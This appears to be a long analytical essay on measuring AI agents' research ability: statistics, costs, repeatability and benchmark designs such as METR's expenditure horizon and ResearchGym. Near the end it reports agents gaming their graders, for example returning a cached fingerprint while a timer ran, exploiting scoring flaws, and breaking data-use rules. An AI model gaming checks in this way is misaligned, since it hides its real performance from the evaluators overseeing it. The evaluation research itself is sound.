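A grader may also know something the agent doesn't. Someone who has written an unpublished paper knows which approaches failed, and someone who has done a very large training run knows whether a new method still outperforms the old one at that size. Either can judge an answer to that one question without being able to recognise good research in general. But a developer with thousands of finished projects has the same advantage, and could turn each one into a training task with a hidden answer, much as Huang proposed for tests. Graders' private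 knowledge will therefore be most useful as a source of reliable grades on questions whose answers the developers don't have.

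## Cost, sample size and repeatability

The two main runs of the shadow evaluations are too few to show how often agents succeed at open-ended research, even with perfect grading. Both runs failed. If runs are independent and have the same chance of success, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0 to 84%. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time still has about a 2.5% chance of failing twice in a row, and the interval excludes only rates that make two failures less likely than that.

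### What a few runs can establish

After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper end of the interval is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If an agent fails all five of its runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 52%. After ten failures in ten runs, the limit is 31%. Both figures come from a two-sided interval, which leaves a probability of 0.025 in each tail. An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can use 0.05 instead. Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more then takes 29 failures in a row, because an agent with a 10% success rate has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of failing 28 times in a row and a 4.7% chance of failing 29 times.

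The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when an agent has two failures and no successes. The standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the agent can never succeed. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for small evaluations and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely has an upper end of 71% after two failures, which is still too high to be of much use.

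Comparing two models takes more runs. If their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs per model is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 30% and 50%, this comes to (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs per model. Very large differences take far fewer runs to detect. If one model succeeds in all four of its runs and the other fails in all four, the difference is statistically significant, because four successes and four failures would split perfectly between equally good models only 3% of the time. With three runs each, a perfect split would happen 10% of the time.

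The precision of the estimate also depends on how many different questions the runs cover. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of all research questions and never on the rest, so its overall rate is 30%. One run on each of 90 questions would estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. With ten runs on each of nine questions, the standard error would be 10.6 points, about the same as for 19 runs on separate questions. Repeating a question shows how much luck affects the result on that question, but measuring research ability in general takes more questions, and each one needs a willing team with an unpublished paper.

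### The price of a comparison

At 3,000 dollars a run, the amount Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model calls, 90 runs of each of two models would cost 540,000 dollars. The table adds the cost of people's time, assuming that an expert spends 20 hours reviewing a paper and someone else spends 20 hours reading the logs, both at 50 dollars an hour.

| Item | One run | 180 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $3,000 | $540,000 |
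| Expert review | $1,000 | $180,000 |
| Reading the logs | $1,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $900,000 |

This estimate leaves out GPU time and setting up the runs, and 50 dollars an hour is low pay for a machine-learning researcher. At 150 dollars an hour, people's time would cost twice as much as the model calls. Model calls in the two main runs cost only about 1,200 dollars per agent. At that rate, they would total 216,000 dollars, less than people's time even at the lower wage. Cheaper models would not solve the problem, because the comparison would still take 7,200 hours of people's time, or about three and a half years of full-time work.

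Giving both models the same questions can lower the number of runs needed. Suppose half of the questions are too hard for either model, and on the rest the weaker model succeeds 60% of the time and the better one always does. Their overall success rates are still 30% and 50%, but about 40 questions are enough, with one run per model on each. The cost falls from 900,000 dollars to 400,000. This example is favourable because the better model never fails where the weaker one succeeds, and it still needs 40 unpublished questions, 20 times as many as Kirgis and colleagues had.

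On a small, clean task, 180 runs can cost very little. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents code that trains a model to predict late flights and asked them to improve it. A program scored the result on a million flights that the agents never saw. At list prices, one run cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another that used the same language model, so 180 runs would cost about $335 even at the higher price.

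The experiments totaled 584 runs, enough to show how misleading a few runs can be. In the main study, six combinations of agent and model did the task 52 times each. For a typical combination, scores varied more between identical runs than average scores varied between the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker of two combinations ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

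Benchmarks with many tasks have the same problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, where most papers report a single run per task. An agent's score over all 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of the benchmark, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined nine papers on methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. The median reported improvement was 3.4 points, which takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method to detect, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the improvements were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point improvement takes between 33 and 181 runs. Evaluators can afford enough runs when the tasks are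 clean, but they often do too few.

### What a single run can show

Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. If an agent publishes an iPhone app with almost no help, that one run shows that it can be done. The evaluator still has to be sure that the agent didn't find the answer online and that nobody did the hard part for it, but a second run wouldn't settle either question about the first.

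One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed again. After one success in one run, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the open model DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 53% at least once in five attempts but only 16% all five times, so after solving a task once it would often fail on the next attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates for a given budget alongside the best result, where the evaluator can afford the extra runs.

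A detailed record can also show how an attempt failed. The logs of the Personas run show clearly that the agent settled on a method after five hours, although it had planned to explore for much longer. Whether agents usually do this is a statistical question. Kirgis and colleagues say that the failures were consistent across all five of their runs, which were two rehearsals, two main runs and the check with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a particular failure appeared in all five, the exact interval for its frequency would be 48% to 100%, so even five runs can show that something is common. This calculation overstates the evidence, though, because the five runs covered only two questions and four of them used the same model. Researchers who look for patterns after reading the logs also tend to find some that fit every run by chance.

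Showing that settling early caused the bad papers is harder still. An evaluator would have to make some agents explore for longer and compare their papers with those of the other agents. The team's 48-hour rule on exploration can't provide that test, because the agents didn't follow it.

### Clean tests also become expensive

Human baselines account for much of the cost of a clean benchmark, and they get more expensive as tasks get longer. If two people attempted each of 50 tasks, and each task took 32 hours, the work would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's original study combined. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, this would cost $160,000. For 160-hour tasks, it would cost $800,000. Both figures assume that everyone succeeds and that METR can find enough people willing to do the work.

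The tasks also have to get longer as agents improve. If the number of tasks and the hourly wage stay the same, the cost of new baselines grows by a factor of 3.3 each year when the time horizon doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 17 when it doubles every 89 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2024. A 160-hour task takes a person four weeks of full-time work, so a new model may come out before the baseline is ready.

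Evaluators can spread this cost over several models. With 13 models, as in METR's original study, $160,000 comes to about $12,300 per model. If models improve so much that the tasks stop being useful after the third model, the cost rises to about $53,000 per model. By contrast, an expert's review of one agent's paper can't be reused to test the next model.

The results also depend heavily on a few long tasks. METR (2026) increased its supply of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, according to METR's list of limitations. Two baselines for each of 300 32-hour tasks would cost $960,000 at the same wage,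 slightly more than the comparison of two models on open-ended research.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions cheaper substitutes, such as having AI models estimate how long a task takes, or using data from people's ordinary work. But someone has to check the models' estimates against human times, and METR has those for few of its long tasks. A model that estimates two-hour tasks well could be badly wrong about two-week ones.

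An automatic grader saves less on longer projects. If a script could grade the diagnosis task and nobody had to read the logs, the cost of a run would fall by 40%, from 5,000 dollars to 3,000. If someone still had to check the logs for cheating, it would fall by only 20%. That check is hard to skip even on clean tasks. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, including the seven highest-scoring runs.

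Clean tests of long projects therefore keep only part of their cost advantage. They are still consistent, since a script will give the same submission the same score five years later, and they don't need a new expert for every new subject.

### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

When researchers say that someone should repeat an evaluation, they can mean three different things.

| What the evaluator does | What it can show | What gets in the way |
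|---|---|---|
| Runs the same agent on the same task | How much the outcome depends on chance | Cost, retired models, changed scaffolds and websites, undocumented human help |
| Asks someone else to grade the same product | How much the verdict depends on the grader | Withheld materials, graders who already know the first verdict |
| Repeats the study with new tasks | Whether the conclusion holds for other questions | Few willing authors, differences in difficulty |

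Running the same agent again will rarely produce the same paper. Evaluators can set a model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always choose the most likely next token, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied about as much, because of small numerical differences in how computers run the model. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to use different strategies. Their tasks were ordinary software fixes, while an agent that works for six days has many more chances to diverge.

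The agent may also have changed. A company can withdraw a model, so nobody outside can run it, or change what it serves under the same name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they could not see which build of a model the hosting company was using. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model, but not with models that companies keep on their own servers, including the Claude and GPT models in the shadow evaluations. The scaffold changes too. Kirgis and colleagues had to patch OpenClaw during their runs, so anyone who installs a later version will be testing a slightly different agent.

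A task also can't be reliably reused once its answer is public. The Personas paper is now online, so its question is no longer a fair test for an agent with web access.

Grading the same paper again avoids most of these problems, because the paper stays the same whatever happens to the model. On the assumptions above, another expert review costs 1,000 dollars, while a new run and its review cost 4,000. Another review would be especially useful for the TabPFN verdict, because Stephan Rabanser, who was on the team that designed the experiment, was also an author of the original TabPFN paper, so the design and the grading were not fully independent. But the agent's TabPFN paper is the only one the team withheld.

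Repeating the study with new tasks is the most demanding of the three, but it provides the most evidence about research in general. Kirgis and colleagues describe shadow evaluations as repeatable in this sense, since any unpublished paper with willing authors can supply a new question. But a different result would be hard to interpret. If agents failed on two questions in 2026 and succeeded on two others in 2027, the cause could be better models or easier questions.

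Undocumented human help makes it hard to repeat a run or a whole study. If one team restarts a stuck agent or tells it to ignore a broken tool but doesn't record this, a second team can't give its agent the same help. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four basics: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of costs alongside results.

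### The objection that these studies are anecdotes

An evaluation with two runs, no standard conditions and no exact way to repeat it looks more like an anecdote than a measurement. Critics can say that the researchers chose the questions, decided when to help and chose which parts of the logs to report. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They write that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of one agent than between two agents.

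The objection is strongest for trends. Suppose agents succeed at none of two projects one year and one of two the next. If the true success rate were 25% in both years, this sequence would still occur about 21% of the time. More years of data don't help much if the questions, graders and scaffolds change every time. METR's trend depends on giving many models the same tasks, and even then the doubling time changed with a new set of tasks.

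If a company sets a safety threshold that requires extra precautions once an agent can complete a research project on its own, a single well-documented success is enough to show that the agent has crossed it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the agent has not. On the cost assumptions above, the 29 failures needed to rule out a 10% success rate would cost 145,000 dollars. A large company could easily afford this, but a lower success rate could still matter. If agents succeed 5% of the time, 1,000 runs would produce about 50 good papers for three million dollars in model calls, or 60,000 dollars each, provided the company could identify the good ones.

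The objection therefore seems to apply to open-ended runs used as reassurance, but not to those used as warnings. A few runs can't show that a model is safe to release, and nobody should use them for that. But they can show that an agent has done something people thought was out of reach, and Kapoor and colleagues value them mainly as early warnings of this kind. Clean benchmarks, the usual alternative, are also becoming less useful for reassurance, because they can rule out an ability only while models still fail them.

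### Which remedies help

Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards, but only if they define success exactly. One forecast for the shadow evaluations was partly about whether an agent would impress its reviewer, and people can still argue about whether it did. "Two reviewers from outside the team both recommend acceptance" would have left less room for argument. The evaluator should also announce the number of runs beforehand, as with papers sent to a conference, though neither precaution makes the sample larger.

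Published logs let critics check the evaluator's account of what happened. But the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that neither people nor automated searches will find everything of interest in them. Publication also makes the task useless for later tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, suggest removing sensitive details and giving only independent evaluators access. This protects the task better but leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

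They also discuss the objection that money for reading logs would be better spent on more runs. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as customer service staff. Reading the logs revealed faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they left those tasks out, the average share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. More runs of the faulty tasks would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Reading logs also seems a better use of money than more runs in very small studies. Reading the logs of two shadow evaluations costs 2,000 dollars on the assumptions above. A third run with its review would cost 4,000 dollars, and if it also failed, the upper limit on the success rate would fall only from 84% to 71%.

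Using several graders shows how much a verdict depends on one person's taste. But even if ten experts agree that two papers are bad, the sample is still only two papers. A second grader for each paper is probably worth paying for, but after that the money would usually be better spent on more questions than on more graders.

Fixed rules for human help matter most when the evaluator can see how the agent is doing. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day, which was reasonable for finding out how well they could do but would distort a comparison between models. If a model has a 20% chance of success by the deadline and a 10% chance of turning a failure into a success with an extra day, the extension raises its success rate to 28%. Another model might look worse only because it didn't get the extra day. Rules can't settle every case, such as whether a crash was the agent's fault,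 but someone who doesn't know which model is running could decide those.

Keeping a few tasks secret is the only one of these remedies that directly helps measure trends, because evaluators can then give every new model the same questions. But researchers want to publish, so a question can't stay secret for long unless a company or institute is willing to hold back the answer. The evaluator also can't release the logs.

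With ten secret questions, an evaluator could still detect only a large improvement. If each question were run once, a new model would have to succeed on at least six that the old model had failed, and fail none that it had passed, for the difference to be statistically significant. The graders' standards could also change between evaluations. To check this, the evaluator could keep the old model's papers and mix them in with the new ones, without telling the graders which are which. If the old papers get lower marks than they did the first time, the graders have become stricter, and the evaluator can allow for that when comparing the two models.

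## Designs that loosen the task but keep a numerical score

An evaluator can keep much of the diagnosis task's freedom and still let a program grade it. She could ask the agent to restore the training method's advantage at 1 billion parameters by any means, rather than explain why the method fails at scale. The program would then score the agent on how much of the advantage it recovers. The agent still has to think of explanations and choose experiments, but it can get a high score without finding the cause.

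RE-Bench already combined a fixed score with a free choice of method, on problems its designers had built for the benchmark. Newer designs take their problems from a live contest or published research, or measure something besides the final score.

### The expenditure horizon

As in RE-Bench, agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026) turned this pattern into a measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person buy the same improvement. The agent's budget covers model calls and computing for experiments. If $S(x)$ is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves for $x$ dollars, and a person needs $c$ dollars for each one percent, the horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which the agent's curve falls back to the human line:

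$$S(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}.$$

An agent with a horizon of $3,300 saves nothing if it runs until it has spent that much. Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each one percent and an agent achieves the first one percent for $1,000, saving $1,500. If the agent then spends another $2,300 to get from 1% to 1.32%, its total of $3,300 equals what a person would have needed. A manager should therefore stop the agent well before the horizon. METR also describes a measure of the saving at the best stopping point, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

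The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight GPUs. It reverses the loss task by fixing the validation loss and scoring the time taken to reach it. Contributors cut that time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, in 82 recorded steps. METR (2026) wrote in an earlier note that such contests are most useful when the task resembles real AI R&D, the history of contributions shows roughly how much human effort progress took, and agents can compete under comparable conditions.

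To estimate the human cost, METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR scaled up all of its estimates by a factor of 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

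The scaling factor depends on only six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, or roughly $1,600 to $3,900 for each one percent. The contributors' figures also leave out some of their work. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The six records took an average of 24 hours each, so if other contributors did as much background thinking, the true cost would be more than double the estimate.

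### What the agents bought

METR ran six models once each, with up to $10,000 per run, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had the largest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about $2,300. Because each model had only one run, some of the difference between models could be luck. METR's error bands cover noise in the timing of each solution, not variation between runs.

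Timing noise was enough to mislead the agents. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training code. If timing noise has a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best of 650 equally fast variants will look about 0.6% faster than average. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished, while Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

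The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed five changes from each of these two models and would merge seven of the ten. The maintainer called only three of those seven good optimisations, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the data-loading code, which the model came up with by timing the steps of its own runs. Two of the rejected changes were tuned too closely to the exact target loss. One of them froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The changes worth merging accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 of human work per one percent of speed-up, they were worth about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

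The agents also spent their money badly. They had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. But cheaper experiments would not lengthen the horizon much, because an agent that never gets beyond 1.5% can't have a horizon longer than 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, however little it spends.

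The assumed cost of human work matters far more. The horizons in this table are METR's, and the speed-ups follow from the formula.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the speed-up at the horizon should stay fairly stable when the assumed human cost changes. That is true between the last two rows but not between the first two. If human labor is assumed to be cheap, the agents fall behind almost at once, and the order of the two models reverses. The $14,400 horizon also exceeds the run's budget, so it appears to rest on extrapolating the agent's curve. It is safer to read the trial in percentages. Spending up to $10,000, the best agents found speed-ups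 of 1% to 1.5%, about as much as one or two typical human contributions.

Repeating the trial with later models will be awkward. METR first tried starting from a November 2024 record, but the models had learned some of the improvements people had made since then. Opus 4.7 even wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". A recent starting point avoids this problem, but it may already include the gains that agents find easily, and an AI set at least one record before March 2026. A better model that starts from a later record could therefore have a shorter horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the July results don't cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

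The speedrun keeps two features of real optimisation work that most benchmarks lack. Skilled people have already worked on the problem for two years, so the easy gains are mostly gone, and the agent's experiments count against a budget. But it lacks the scale of real work and the uncertainty about success. The model is tiny, and a researcher can test an idea in under two minutes, whereas a new way of training a leading model may need millions of dollars of computing before anyone knows whether it works.

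### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares agents that work alone with people who work alone, but researchers usually work with agents. It has become hard to measure the effect of AI tools by giving them to some people and withholding them from others, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. After METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed down experienced developers, they began a larger one in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the trial would understate its benefit. Time records also became unreliable when people ran several agents at once.

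The choice of tasks caused another problem. Some developers told METR (2026) that they attempted different tasks when they had agents, choosing ones that suited AI. In a separate paper on this kind of substitution, METR distinguishes AI's effects on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of their work. These effects can be very different. For example, if an agent makes charts ten times as fast, a researcher may make ten times as many, but most of the extra charts may have little use.

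METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, avoids several of these problems because participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't choose tasks that suited it. They all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so METR estimates a speed-up of 8 / 4.4 = 1.8 times.

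The figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either one makes people compared with having no AI. It also depends on how steadily people make progress. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's runtime by 50% after four hours and 52% after eight. If the newer model gets people to 52% in four hours, it makes them twice as fast by this measure, although both groups may finish with nearly the same result. On a task where progress is steadier, a twofold speed-up would mean a much larger difference in results.

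Human hours are also only part of the cost. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. Eight hours of a person's time at $150 an hour would cost half that. If the newer model halves the hours but doubles the bill for model calls, a company with these costs would spend more in total, although it might accept that to get results sooner.

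METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that has had less review than its research posts. Unlike the other designs here, the pilot includes cooperation between people and agents. But it covers only one task, and agents already do best on tasks with a measurable runtime. A speed-up of 1.8 on this script is therefore weak evidence of how much faster the same people would solve the diagnosis task.

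### Withholding a published method

*ResearchGym* requires a new idea, which speeding up a script may not. It gives the agent a published paper's data, baselines and scoring code but withholds the paper's method, so the agent has to invent a replacement and try to beat the baselines. The benchmark has five tasks, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and explaining predictions from time series. To hide the original answers, its designers blocked 160 web addresses and limited web searches to material from before October 2024.

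An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 for model calls. It beat the best baseline in one of the 15 runs, on a time series task, where its overall score was also higher than the original paper's. That score averages two measures. The agent scored 0.589 on the first, against 0.463 for the paper's method, but 0.525 on the second, below both the paper's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. A researcher who cared mainly about the second measure would not have called this run a success.

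The scale hides how badly some of the other runs went. *ResearchGym* divides the agent's score by the published method's, so an agent can score above 0.9 even when it does worse than the baseline it started with. In a task on teaching a model new categories without it forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the published method. This gives 80.4 / 88.0 = 0.91, which looks close to success. RE-Bench's formula, with the baseline at 0 and the published method at 1, would give about −5.

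The agent's progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and extending the best run on each task by 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results. The agent also kept returning to the same ideas. In more than 20 runs on the task about new categories, every method followed the same recipe under a different name.

In another test, the agent got a short description of the published method's main idea, without code or settings, and still didn't beat the baselines. On one reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea accurately, but the part of its program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. Owen and Bye later found a similar result when they gave agents the SDPO paper.

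GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the newest models in the paper, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, came out a few months later. They too failed to match any of the published methods. These results are old for late 2026, when agents at OpenAI completed twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they had in March. Agents did much better in *Scientist World*, which similarly withholds the method, though a win there can be by a tiny margin. Running newer models on ResearchGym would not settle how much they have improved, because all five papers date from 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

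ResearchGym recreates the situation of a researcher who joins a project with working code and known baselines and has to improve on them. It leaves out research that doesn't fit this format. The designers began with 1,387 prominent conference papers. Filters for objective scoring, public code and data, and modest computing needs left 90, or about 6%, from which people chose five. Every task also has a known solution, whereas a research team can spend months on a question that turns out to have none.

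### Where a long run loses its progress

ResearchGym's designers had to read logs to find out why runs failed. *Beyond Final Scores* gets some of this information from a program. Its 36 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code or improving a small model, each come with working but deliberately poor starting code. The agent has to save its work after every round of changes, and the program scores each saved version. From this record the evaluators compute three measures:

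- **Solution framing** is high if the agent's best score so far rises early and far.
- **Execution** is high if the saved versions run and give correct results without many failed attempts to build them.
- **Feedback control** is high if the agent keeps its best version to the end and recovers quickly when a change makes things worse.

All seven models scored well on execution, from 0.88 to 0.97. Their scores on solution framing were lower and varied more, from 0.47 to 0.61. The agents' weaknesses also depended on the task. When writing GPU code, they had trouble finding improvements but rarely lost the ones they found. In model development, nearly every version ran, but the agents often ended with a worse version than one they had found earlier.

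These measures can mislead too. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final scores, but Gemini did better on feedback control, 0.92 to 0.86. Gemini saved fewer than three scored versions per run on average, while GPT-5.5 saved ten, so Gemini had fewer chances to lower its score. When its score fell, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Solution framing also measures only results, so a good idea with a faulty implementation gets no credit.

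The TabPFN agent never restarted its project, and one experiment tested whether restarting helps. Halfway through a run, the evaluators gave an agent's current solution to a fresh copy without its notes or memory, then compared the next version from each. For six of the seven models, the original agent did better on average, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller number of cases it did worse, because it kept a wrong conclusion or stayed close to a mediocre solution. So restarting usually gives a worse result at first. But the experiment looked only one version ahead, and an agent that has gone wrong might need many more rounds to benefit from a fresh start.

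Agents that can choose their own methods can also cheat. Of the 252 best solutions, 16 exploited a flaw in the scoring, compared with the three that reviewers considered novel. In a related experiment, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them in another. On a task that asked for a faster way to compute a digital fingerprint of some data, Gemini 3.1 Pro reused a trick it had learned for satisfying a scoring program. It computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored copy when the timer was running. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the calculation was no faster.

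The evaluation cost about $100,000 in model calls, which would pay for only 20 shadow evaluations at $5,000 each. It is cheap because a program can score every step. The design therefore keeps the long sequence of attempts and setbacks, but only for work in which each step has a score. In the diagnosis task, an experiment that rules out the learning rate as the cause is progress, even though nothing measurable has improved. By these measures, an agent that spent three days eliminating wrong explanations would appear to have achieved nothing until the last hour.

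### Someone else has chosen the goal

The agents in all these designs can choose how to work but not what to work on. The speedrun's founders, the original papers' authors or the evaluators chose the problem. METR's criteria for a problem that suits an expenditure horizon include a well-defined score, steady progress and cheap checking. METR warns that each of these requirements narrows the range of problems and could make agents look more useful for AI R&D than they are.

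A fixed goal also gives equal credit to improvements of very different value. One contribution to the speedrun was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training that other developers have since widely adopted. If Muon and a better-tuned stopping point each saved one second, they would receive the same score. The maintainer could distinguish between such contributions, and thought the agents' changes would be "less useful for helping out on other models".

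A researcher free to set her own goal might stop trying to shorten an 86-second run and instead test whether the existing improvements also work on a model a hundred times larger. For a company that trains large models, the answer could be worth far more than cutting another one percent from the run time. In METR's trial, an agent that spent its $10,000 on that question would have had an expenditure horizon of zero.
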